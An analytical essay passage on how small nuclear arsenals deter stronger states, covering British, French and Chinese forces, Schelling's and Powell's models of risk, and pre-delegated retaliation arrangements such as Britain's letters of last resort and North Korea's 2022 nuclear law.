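Britain's forces were assigned to NATO, which already had thousands of American warheads behind it, so British governments had to explain what theirs added. They argued that it created a second centre of decision. If Soviet leaders came to believe that the United States would hold back in a European war, they would still have to worry that Britain might use its own weapons. In a memorandum of July 1980, the Ministry of Defence said that Britain was a much smaller prize than the United States, so a smaller penalty could deter an attack on it. It added that an enemy might doubt the resolve of a government whose force had only a modest chance of causing intolerable damage, which means that a low *s* can also make *r* look low.

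Suppose Moscow believed there was a 20 per cent chance that the United States would respond, and the same chance that Britain would. If the two decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would respond would be 36 per cent. But both governments would have had the same fears, so their decisions would not have been fully independent, and the real gain was probably smaller.

De Gaulle privately hoped that French nuclear use would drag the Americans into the war. He compared France to a man walking through an ammunition depot with a lighter, who would blow up first but take everyone nearby with him.

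France's force was larger than Britain's. Britain guaranteed one submarine at sea and often had two. From 1983 to 1992 France kept three on patrol, with 48 missiles between them, and also had land-based missiles and bombers. At first each submarine missile carried one large warhead. If French missiles were as reliable as British planners expected Polaris to be, about 39 of the 48 would have reached their targets if there were no defences. Since 1996 France too has guaranteed only one submarine at sea, though it can send out more and still has nuclear-armed aircraft. Britain, as Erästö notes, relies on submarines alone. When only one submarine is on patrol, an enemy that sank it could destroy every warhead at sea.

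France and Britain also meant different things by independence. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads but gets its missiles from the United States. A prime minister can order a launch without American consent, even after death, through sealed "letters of last resort". This protects Britain against American hesitation in a crisis, but not against a long American refusal to support the missiles. Britain also depended on American intelligence about Moscow's defences to estimate whether its warheads would get through. France paid much more to build almost everything itself.

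### McNamara's and Aron's objections

In a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962, McNamara called small national nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He thought such a force might invite a first strike in a crisis, and that using it against a great power's cities would be suicide. He soon explained that he did not mean Britain's bombers, which operated under joint plans with the Americans, so his criticism applied mainly to France.

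He was right about obsolescence, as Chevaline showed within about a decade. His point about vulnerability was fair for a few dozen bombers but much weaker once France had submarines. Gallois replied that if using nuclear weapons against a great power was suicidal, no country would do it for an ally, so it was the American promise that lacked credibility. General André Beaufre argued more mildly that an extra nuclear decision-maker made Soviet calculations harder and so strengthened the whole alliance.

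Raymond Aron, a French political scientist who knew American strategic thinking well, thought the French force too vulnerable and too weak to deter the Soviet Union by itself, and called Gallois's theories a "logical delirium". Still, he saw some use for the force as insurance against an unpredictable future and as a way to make Washington discuss strategy seriously. Poirier and Méry, who both helped shape French doctrine, also accepted that deterrence of the strong by the weak might not work if France faced the Soviet Union alone.

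The reasoning behind the five-city standard gave French and British officials a partial answer. Even if France or Britain fought alone, the damage it inflicted would leave the Soviet Union weaker against an unharmed United States. This increases *L* without adding warheads. But it depends on a strong third party, so it does little for a weak state facing a power with no close rival.

### Deterrence under someone else's umbrella

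The Soviet Union did not attack France or Britain, nor did it attack West Germany, Italy or Norway, which had no nuclear weapons of their own. All five were American allies, so the absence of an attack does not show how much French and British warheads contributed to deterrence.

France fell short of its own targets until about 1980, and between 1976 and 1982 Britain could not count on hitting Moscow with one submarine. These gaps do not settle how much damage France and Britain had to threaten to deter the Soviet Union. If neither gap tempted it to attack, that may be because less damage was enough, because American forces provided most of the deterrence, or because Soviet leaders did not know how large the gaps were.

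Quinlan argued in 1977 that Moscow's missile defences could only be meant for British, French or Chinese missiles, since the Americans could swamp them. If so, Soviet leaders took small arsenals seriously enough to spend heavily on stopping them. But Quinlan was defending Chevaline when he wrote this, and a government may build defences for other reasons, such as the hope of improving them later.

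### Doctrine in 2025 and 2026

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. The official figure had been fewer than 300 (Barone 2026, *More warheads, less transparency*). Macron said that France would no longer publish a figure, and he confirmed that it might use a single nuclear strike as a final warning.

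France still sizes its arsenal to inflict "unacceptable damage on any state that threatens our vital interests", according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, and does not base its size on other countries' forces. To explain the increase, the ministry points to closer cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China. A government that might have to deter several states at once could want more warheads without wanting to do more damage to each.

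Macron also introduced "forward deterrence". Allies would take part in French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily send aircraft from its nuclear forces to Germany, Poland, Sweden and four other countries, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). The policy draws on an older idea, held by French governments since the 1972 White Paper, that events abroad can affect the country's vital interests, as Fayet (2026) points out in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*. Macron presented the change as a complement to NATO's deterrent, and Barone reports that he kept the weapons entirely under French control.

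Britain raised its warhead ceiling to 260 in 2021 and stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile. It says it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and deliberately leaves unclear when and on what scale. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 kept the permanent submarine patrol and backed a new British warhead. That same month the government said it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO. Britain could not use those bombs without American consent, so they would not add to its ability to act independently. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that their nuclear forces remained independent but that they could coordinate them.

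## Surviving a first strike: China's early arsenal

Britain could rely on one hidden submarine, and France at times on three, but China had nothing comparable during the Cold War. Its early bombers and missiles were few and slow to prepare, and an enemy that knew where they were could have destroyed them on the ground. China's early arsenal is therefore a good test of how low *s*, the chance that warheads survive and reach their targets, can fall before a stronger state stops worrying about retaliation.

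### Why a second strike is hard

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterring an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it". He considered the number of bombers a country owns in peacetime a poor guide to what it could do after a surprise attack. The paper challenged an assumption, common in the West in the late 1950s, that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other more or less automatically.

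Wohlstetter listed the hurdles a retaliatory force must clear. It must run safely and affordably for years in peacetime. After an enemy attack, the force must survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets despite civil defence. Because the attacker chooses when to strike, the surviving bombers would arrive in small, uncoordinated groups and face alerted defences. The chances multiply, so a bomber with an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles has only about a one-in-three chance of clearing them all.

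Wohlstetter was worried about the United States, which had far more money to protect its forces than any weak state has. A February 1959 article in what is now Air & Space Forces Magazine took him to mean that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". This conclusion suited the Air Force, but it doesn't quite follow. Extra bombers parked at the same few bases would add little, because the same attack would destroy them.

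### The attacker's doubt

The American political scientist Avery Goldstein studied China, Britain and France in *Deterrence and Security in the 21st Century* (2000). He argued that an attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would succeed can protect even a vulnerable force, because the attacker can exploit the defender's weaknesses only if it knows about them.

In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, accepts the logic but thinks Goldstein is too optimistic, because the doubt may be too small to deter. He replaces the Cold War strategists' question "how much is enough?" with "how uncertain is enough?" He also rejects the opposite view, that the United States could disarm China, which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press put forward in 2006. Wu thinks they unreasonably assumed perfect American intelligence.

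Some arithmetic shows why an attacker might hesitate. Suppose the defender has *n* launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with probability *f*. The chance that at least one survives is

*1 − fⁿ*

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least 1 of 20 survives | At least 1 of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 5% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher will almost certainly miss at least one of 50. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all of even 20 launchers, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

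A superpower can improve its odds by aiming several warheads at each launcher. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, two have a 99 per cent chance and three have 99.9 per cent. Firing three at each of 20 launchers would take 60 warheads, a small share of a superpower's arsenal, and leave only a 2 per cent chance that any launcher survived. But this works only if the attacker knows where to aim. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about a launcher's location, its chance of destroying that launcher cannot rise above 90 per cent, however many warheads it fires at the suspected location. For a poor state facing a rich one, concealment is therefore more useful than thicker concrete.

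These calculations again assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would no longer be true after a single intelligence breakthrough. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the attacker has located the whole force, perhaps through a spy with a list of sites, a broken code or software that tracks launchers in satellite images, and can destroy all of it. Otherwise, the attacker destroys each launcher with 90 per cent probability, as before. The chance that at least one launcher survives falls from 88 to 61 per cent for a force of 20 and from 99.5 to 70 per cent for a force of 50. Even a thousand launchers would not raise that chance above 70 per cent, because the breakthrough exposes them all.

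Other shared weaknesses have the same effect. Wu points out that Chinese mobile missiles could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand. An enemy that found and destroyed every such site could make the missiles unusable without hitting them.

### American plans to stop the first bomb

American leaders considered attacking the Chinese programme before it produced a weapon. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed their discussions from declassified documents in a 2000 article, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes and considered sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

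Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political damage and risks of an attack. He also doubted that the United States could identify all the important sites, and thought China could rebuild what it lost. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers, including McGeorge Bundy, agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation at that point. They left open a strike if war with China broke out for other reasons. Bundy then raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted.

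China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which of China's nuclear plants mattered most.

China had no nuclear warheads to deter an attack in September 1964. American leaders held back because they expected to gain little, doubted their intelligence reports and did not want to start a war with China. In the model's terms, *G* was low. The same reasons could have kept a stronger state from attacking once China had a few bombs, so it is hard to credit those bombs with the peace that followed.

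### A small force in caves

The nuclear device China tested in 1964 sat on a tower and could not have reached an enemy. China dropped a nuclear bomb from an aircraft in May 1965 and fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966. Wu's history of China's nuclear force describes four of its main weapons as follows.

| Weapon | In service from | Range | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
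| H-6 bomber | 1965 | 5,760 km | Slow and easy for air defences to shoot down |
| DF-2A missile | 1966 | 1,250 km | Needed fixed facilities and had to launch within hours of fuelling |
| DF-3 missile | 1971 | 2,650 km | Mobile, but needed many trucks and at first four hours' preparation |
| DF-5 missile | 1981 | 12,000 km | Liquid-fuelled and in a fixed silo |

The DF-5 was the first Chinese missile able to reach the mainland United States, so for 17 years after China's first nuclear test, it could threaten only American bases and allies in Asia. China still had few DF-5s in the early 1990s, with counts ranging from four to about 20. Its first missile submarine was noisy and apparently never went on a deterrent patrol.

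China relied on hiding its weapons. Crews kept the DF-4, a missile with a range of 4,750 kilometres, in caves. They prepared it there, then brought it outside to raise, fuel and fire it. China camouflaged its silos and reportedly built dummy ones. Mobile launchers stopped and hid when a foreign satellite was due overhead. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, soon to be China's most powerful leader, described the idea as using modern weapons to fight a guerrilla war. By 1995 soldiers had finished a large network of tunnels for the missile force.

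The 1991 Gulf War showed how well mobility and concealment can work. American and allied aircraft made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, yet there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against applying this directly to China, because American intelligence agencies put much more effort into finding Chinese nuclear weapons in peacetime than they had into finding Iraqi Scuds.

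Some of China's own choices also made retaliation less certain. It kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so it would have needed warning of an attack to get ready. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham 2019) finds that Chinese leaders put their own strict control over the weapons ahead of the survival of the command system. This reduced the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch but lowered *s* in a surprise attack.

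On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The Atlantic Council (2021) links this policy to the arsenal's limited purpose of deterring nuclear threats like those China had faced earlier. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike". Chinese leaders relied on "people's war", a long struggle by a huge population across a vast territory, to defend against invasion. In 1978 Deng still described China's bombs as few and symbolic, and said he was not worried about a Soviet invasion because China had territory, people and experience of long wars.

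### The border conflict of 1969

The Soviet Union tested this protection less than five years after China's first bomb. The two communist governments had become enemies, and both claimed Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River on their eastern border. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards there and killed about 30. The two sides fought a larger battle on 15 March. A few days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, but a Chinese operator refused to connect him. In August, Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese patrol thousands of kilometres to the west, on the border of Xinjiang.

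Soviet officials then began to hint at nuclear war. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear facilities. Late that month American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stop flying, a step that lets crews prepare all their aircraft at once. Kissinger thought this could be a sign of a coming attack and was at the very least a brutal warning. On 28 August *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, warned that a war with China would involve "lethal armament and modern means of delivery".

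The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September 1969. They agreed to resume border talks, and Zhou said that China would resist a preventive war "to the end". Five days later Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist widely known to work for the KGB, raised in a London newspaper the possibility of a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

As the talks approached, most Chinese leaders left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack. On 17 October Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the armed forces, including the missile force, on alert. Wu, writing in 2013, called this the only time that China had placed its nuclear forces on alert. The talks opened in Beijing on 20 October and continued for years without settling the border, but the danger of war receded.

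The Soviet Union never carried out the attack, which is the main evidence that the bombs protected China. China's DF-2A missile could reach several cities in the Soviet Far East, and an H-6 bomber could in theory have flown one way to Moscow. By Bundy's reasoning, even a slim chance of losing a city should have mattered to Soviet leaders.

Soviet leaders seem to have worried little about Chinese nuclear retaliation. China had two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 and DF-2A missiles, according to Wu. Vitaly Shlykov, who later oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates, recalled that the Soviets did not fear China's nuclear potential in this period. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, wanted unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to get rid of the Chinese threat "once and for all". Another Soviet commander,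 Nikolai Ogarkov, told Shevchenko in 1970 that a large nuclear attack would mean world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. This evidence comes from memoirs and interviews and deserves some caution, but it agrees with what Chinese leaders said at the time. Zhou spoke of resistance and did not mention nuclear retaliation.

Soviet leaders also had to consider the United States. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the American under secretary of state, said publicly that his government would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. An attack might have pushed China and the United States closer together, which happened anyway after 1971.

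The arsenal may have increased the danger, because Soviet officials were hinting at a strike on China's nuclear facilities. An enemy has a reason to attack a young programme before it grows, which raises *G* while *s* is still close to zero. The political scientist Lyle Goldstein concluded from the crisis that such an unequal balance is unstable because it tempts the stronger side to start a preventive war. Wu agrees about the period before a new nuclear state has mobile missiles and can hide them.

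China's return to talks is weak evidence that Soviet threats succeeded, although Kroenig's dataset of nuclear crises counts it as a success. The Soviet Union had wanted talks since March and got no border settlement from them. China's nuclear weapons probably contributed little to the outcome. Its size and the difficulty of occupying it also made an attack unattractive, so a small state with two bombers could not expect the same result.

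### How many missiles were enough?

American officials took the Chinese force more seriously a few years later. In August 1971 Kissinger said that the United States had some ability to disarm China, but none to disarm the Soviet Union. In 1974 an American intelligence estimate concluded that China had achieved "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union through concealment, mobility and hardening. China had only about 25 DF-3 missiles, which Wu finds a surprisingly low threshold for credible retaliation.

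Chinese leaders were less impressed because they knew how badly the missile force worked. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976, factional fighting disrupted the missile industry. The force's first commander lost his post in 1967 before anyone had told him he had been appointed. One factory made only seven guidance platforms between 1971 and 1977. Most units could not launch without civilian technicians, and until the early 1980s the departure of experienced soldiers left them unable to operate their missiles for about half of each year. The force took up combat duty only in 1984, which is when Wu thinks China's leaders became confident that it could retaliate.

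For about ten years, the arsenal looked more dangerous to Washington than to Beijing. Satellites could photograph the missiles but could not show how poorly their crews were trained, so American analysts assumed that the missiles would work. This was lucky for China, because an enemy with a good source inside the missile force could have learned about the poor training.

Wu's threshold is better evidence of what American analysts believed than of what deters an attack. An intelligence estimate doesn't show that leaders decided against attacking, and by 1974 the United States was improving its relations with China and had little reason to strike. For the Soviet side, Wu relies on a Russian military scholar who wrote twenty years later that China had substantial nuclear forces only from 1974.

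*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and finds that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured". The force was highly vulnerable in 2000, when the missiles that could reach the mainland United States were DF-5s in silos. By 2010 China also had the DF-31, a solid-fuelled missile on a road-mobile launcher, but Wu found that China still could not be sure of landing even one warhead.

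Wu's results are probabilities that vary with the scenario and the size of the retaliation, not a single count of surviving warheads for each date. *Threading the Needle*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses them to argue that a second-strike capability is a matter of degree. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. The model supports this as an account of what Chinese leaders accepted, but it cannot show that meeting this standard would have deterred an American government that badly wanted to attack.

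### Why China stopped being content with a few

China has since moved away from a small arsenal. In 2020 the Pentagon put its warhead stockpile in the low 200s. Asia Times reports estimates by Kristensen and Korda that the stockpile had reached at least 600 by January 2025, after growing by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. They also estimate that China had completed about 350 new missile silos. Their figure of 620 warheads for the start of 2026 implies slower growth in 2025, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove a slowdown.

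Missile defence is one plausible reason China has expanded its arsenal. The Clinton administration's 1999 plan aimed to stop up to 20 incoming missiles, roughly the number of Chinese missiles that could then reach the United States, according to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025). Interceptors especially weaken a small force because they stop a certain number of missiles rather than a certain share. A first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of 20 missiles would leave two, which a modest defence might stop. The US Defense Department now credits China with about 400 intercontinental missiles, according to *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025). An equally successful strike on those would leave 40. The United States has 44 interceptors built for this purpose and would probably fire more than one at each missile, so it probably could not engage all 40.

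Unlike the caves, the silos are easy for satellites to see, but they help protect the arsenal by using up an attacker's warheads. Aiming two warheads at each of 350 silos would take 700, about 40 per cent of the warheads the United States has deployed, and leave fewer for the mobile missiles. In *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Arms Control Association, 2023), Cunningham asks why China turned to silos after two decades of making its missiles more mobile, and why it waited so long to build a stronger retaliatory force.

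China may be expanding its nuclear forces for reasons beyond surviving a first strike. *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023) compared six possible motives with the forces China was building. It found strong evidence for three: a more secure second strike, a "nuclear shield" that would discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan, and great-power status. It found the least support for the idea that China wants nuclear superiority or weapons for battlefield use. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) also puts more weight on politics and on the leadership's belief that a larger arsenal will make the United States treat China with more restraint.

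Some Chinese experts still describe deterrence in terms of an attacker's doubt. Wang Xiangsui, a retired colonel, said in 2020 that changes over the previous 20 years, including the tunnels, had left the United States facing "increasing uncertainties" about a nuclear strike (ABS-CBN, *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*). Other Chinese experts wanted clearer reassurance and, according to Glaser and Fetter (2016), grew distrustful when American officials would not say whether they accepted that each country could devastate the other.

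The build-up suggests that Chinese leaders no longer think a couple of hundred warheads are enough against the United States, at least for their current aims. This does not mean the earlier force failed. Since then, American sensors, precise conventional weapons and missile defences have improved, and a war over Taiwan would give the United States a stronger reason to strike than it had in the 1980s. China can also afford a larger arsenal now. A state with North Korea's budget could not build and fill 350 silos, so it still depends mostly on hiding its weapons.

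## Why a threat of retaliation by the weaker side is believed

A warhead that survives an attack deters only if the attacker expects someone to fire it. Since firing would probably be suicidal for a weak state, an American president might expect Kim Jong Un to accept almost any lesser loss instead. The superpowers had the same problem during the Cold War, but each could destroy the other. A state with 60 warheads would lose everything while its opponent lost a few cities. This asymmetry makes it harder to explain why an attacker would put *r*, the chance of a launch, much above zero.

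### A risk that nobody fully controls

The best-known answer comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960, he argued that a government can credibly threaten a risk of nuclear war even when it cannot credibly threaten to start one. In a crisis, forces go on alert, commanders misread signals and leaders act on false reports, so a war can begin without anyone deliberately choosing it. Schelling called threatening such a risk a threat that leaves something to chance. The stronger side has to worry about the risk even if it is sure the weaker side's leaders want to live.

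Thomas Schelling's simplest illustration uses a rowing boat. If a passenger threatens to drown everyone aboard unless someone else rows, nobody believes him. He is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat, because it may tip over even though nobody wants it to.

Schelling also applied the idea to a small nuclear force. In his example, a European country with a modest arsenal tells the Soviet Union to leave Hungary or suffer terrible damage. Soviet leaders would ignore the threat because the country could not make itself carry out something so suicidal. If it instead sent one nuclear missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a device that detonates it at random, every flight would add to the danger of a general war, and Soviet leaders could end that danger by withdrawing. Schelling meant this as an analogy, and a real government that tried it would probably lose its launchers within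 a day. But putting missiles on alert, moving warheads out of storage or fighting a small border war can create the same kind of risk.

Even a small risk becomes serious if it lasts. A 1 per cent chance of disaster each week adds up to about 10 per cent over ten weeks and 41 per cent over a year. The weaker side runs this risk too, which limits how much risk a sane government will create. If the stronger side holds out, the weaker one may back down first.

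Schelling was sceptical of the idea that a government should just keep its enemy guessing. If the government says it will choose whether to retaliate, the enemy can work out that it would probably choose not to. Uncertainty helps only if the government itself cannot be sure what it will do. The American political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott trace part of this uncertainty to leaders, who differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions. A leader can therefore frighten an enemy without automating the decision to retaliate.

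### How much risk each side will accept

The American political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). Two states are in a crisis that grows more dangerous the longer it lasts. It ends when one of them backs down or when events go out of control. Let *W* be what a state gains by prevailing, *C* what it loses by giving in, and *D* what it loses in a nuclear disaster. It will accept a risk *q* in order to prevail as long as

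*W(1 − q) − Dq ≥ −C*

The largest risk it will accept, which Powell calls its resolve, is therefore

*(W + C) / (W + D)*

Some invented numbers show why survival matters. A government facing overthrow might put *W* at 100, *C* at 900 and *D* at 1,000, which gives it a resolve of 91 per cent. The state trying to overthrow it might have the same *W* and *D* but put *C* at only 20, which gives it a resolve of 11 per cent. In a quarrel over a single air raid, the weaker side might put *W* and *C* at 20 each, while the stronger side puts *W* at 20 and *C* at 10. With *D* unchanged, their resolve falls to about 4 and 3 per cent, and neither side can easily tell which of them is more determined.

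Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks and even the loser bears the risk it bid. A state that knows its opponent will outbid it does best to stay out. When one side is obviously more determined, there is no crisis, so a threat can work without being tested. Powell concludes that a small nuclear state will generally deter the United States from trying to overthrow its government. Crises break out when each side thinks it is probably the more determined. Even then, both sides stop well short of the most risk they would accept. In one of Powell's examples, a state willing to accept a 10 per cent risk for certain victory runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent, because holding out longer makes victory only somewhat more likely.

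The weak government's resolve depends heavily on *C*, and is high only if its leaders regard losing power as nearly as bad as annihilation. The stronger state can weaken that resolve by offering the leaders safe exile or convincing them that its aims are limited. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin have since used statistics to study resolve in crises between states with unequal arsenals.

Missile defence raises the stronger state's resolve. If defences stop a share *e* of the expected damage, that state acts as though the damage from a disaster would be only *(1 − e)D*. In the overthrow example, defences that are 80 per cent effective would raise its resolve from 11 to 40 per cent, and defences that are 95 per cent effective would raise it to 80 per cent. Powell found that defences make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely unless they are almost perfect. The risk rises even if American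 leaders do not overestimate their defences, because better-protected leaders have good reason to push harder and the opponent may still be willing to resist.

### What a stronger army does to the risk

Military strength plays almost no part in that version of brinkmanship, which is a serious gap when one side has a far better army. Powell tried to address this in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In the revised model, a state that uses more force is more likely to win if the war stays under control, but it also raises the risk of the war getting out of control. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side. A small arsenal could therefore lead a superpower to fight with only part of its strength, even if it does not prevent the attack. Powell also found that when extra force quickly raises the nuclear risk, large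 wars become less likely and small ones more likely, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, disputes the assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. Accidents and misjudgements take time to happen, and one-sided wars tend to end quickly. If *h* is the rate at which a war turns nuclear, *v* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, and *a* sets how fast conventional wars end, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

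*h / (h + a / (v(1 − v)))*

Suppose *h* is 0.02 a month and *a* is 0.25. An even war, with *v* at 0.5, lasts about a month on average and carries a 2 per cent nuclear risk. If the defender has only a 5 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts about six days and the risk falls to 0.4 per cent. Schram thinks this helps to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully, and why India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019.

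This hurts a weak state that relies on Schelling's kind of risk, since a superpower could hope to finish the fighting before much went wrong. Nuclear danger can also frighten the defender into giving way, so Schram regards it as an imperfect substitute for soldiers. However, the model covers only disputes in which neither side would launch deliberately. In a war to overthrow a government, a quick victory would also quickly leave the government with nothing left to lose.

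*Threading the Needle* argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed state with conventional threats if a limited operation would succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect. A weak state facing such an opponent has reason to make escalation harder to avoid.

### Orders given in advance

One way to make the threat believable is to decide on retaliation before an attack, so that killing or frightening the leaders does not prevent it. Britain's letters of last resort are a mild version. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, who keep the letters in safes on board and open them only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The prime minister is thought to choose between retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide, and putting the submarine under an ally's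 command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. Because no enemy can know what the letters contain, they deter an attack equally well even if the prime minister has secretly forbidden retaliation.

The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Leaders could activate it in a crisis, and if sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but kept people in the system. Perimeter stayed secret until the 1990s, which makes little sense for a deterrent. It may have been meant partly to restrain Soviet leaders. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths,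 they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once.

North Korea announced its arrangement in a law on nuclear forces enacted on 8 September 2022. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately to destroy the hostile forces", according to the translation in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law*. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The association reads the provision as a warning against a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership, which South Korean and American forces have simulated in joint exercises.

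The threshold for automatic retaliation in North Korea's law is much lower than Britain's or the Soviet Union's. An attack only has to endanger the command system, even if there has been no nuclear explosion and the leader is alive. "Automatically" could mean that officers carry out a plan made beforehand, not that a machine decides. The law still gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes the command provisions as a balancing act, because Kim wants nobody else to be able to fire the weapons while he is in charge but wants someone to fire them if he is killed.

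The law also lists wider conditions for nuclear use. According to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, they include an attack on important strategic targets, whether under way or imminent, and a military need "to prevent the expansion of a war and seize the initiative". Threats to use nuclear weapons under these conditions are harder to believe because the conditions cover far more than the survival of the government.

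If the stronger state believes the automatic provision, it has two reasons not to attack the leadership. A launch becomes more likely, which raises *r*, and killing Kim can no longer be expected to disarm the country, which lowers *G*. But the law is only a declaration, and as Schelling pointed out, a government cannot raise the risk of war just by saying so. Outsiders cannot see whether any North Korean officers hold usable weapons and the authority to fire them. Officers who outlived Kim might also choose not to risk their lives to avenge him.

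### Narang's three postures

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, argues that how a weak state plans to use its nuclear weapons determines what they deter. In *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013), he accused deterrence scholars of an "existential bias", the assumption that any state with a bomb should be able to deter armed conflict. Statistical studies had built this assumption into their data by recording only whether a state had nuclear weapons. Narang instead recorded each state's posture, meaning its forces, its plans for using them and its system of command, and sorted six regional powers into three groups.

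| Posture | Main purpose of the weapons | States |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To make a powerful patron intervene on the state's behalf | South Africa; Israel until 1991; Pakistan until 1998 |
| Assured retaliation | To answer a nuclear attack after absorbing it | China; India; Israel since 1991 |
| Asymmetric escalation | To stop a conventional attack by using nuclear weapons first | France; Pakistan since 1998 |

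Narang then compared how well each posture deterred other states from starting and escalating armed conflicts. He found that, of the three, only asymmetric escalation reliably deterred conventional attack. His 2014 book, *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, added case studies of all six countries and of several crises.

The statistical result depends mainly on Pakistan. Only two of the six states, France and Pakistan, adopted asymmetric escalation, and France is a poor test because it is an American ally. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, treats Pakistan's change of posture in 1998 as almost an experiment, because India's posture stayed the same. But both countries also tested nuclear weapons that year, which removed any doubt that they had them.

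Andrew Coe, a political scientist, makes a different criticism in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of the book. Narang's statistics leave out how severe a threat each state faces, though a state with a dangerous neighbour is more likely both to choose certain postures and to be attacked. Narang concedes that his statistics "do not provide valid causal inferences". Still, the omission probably biases the results against his main finding. In his own theory, states that face a severe threat and have no patron choose asymmetric escalation, and such states would be expected to suffer more attacks.

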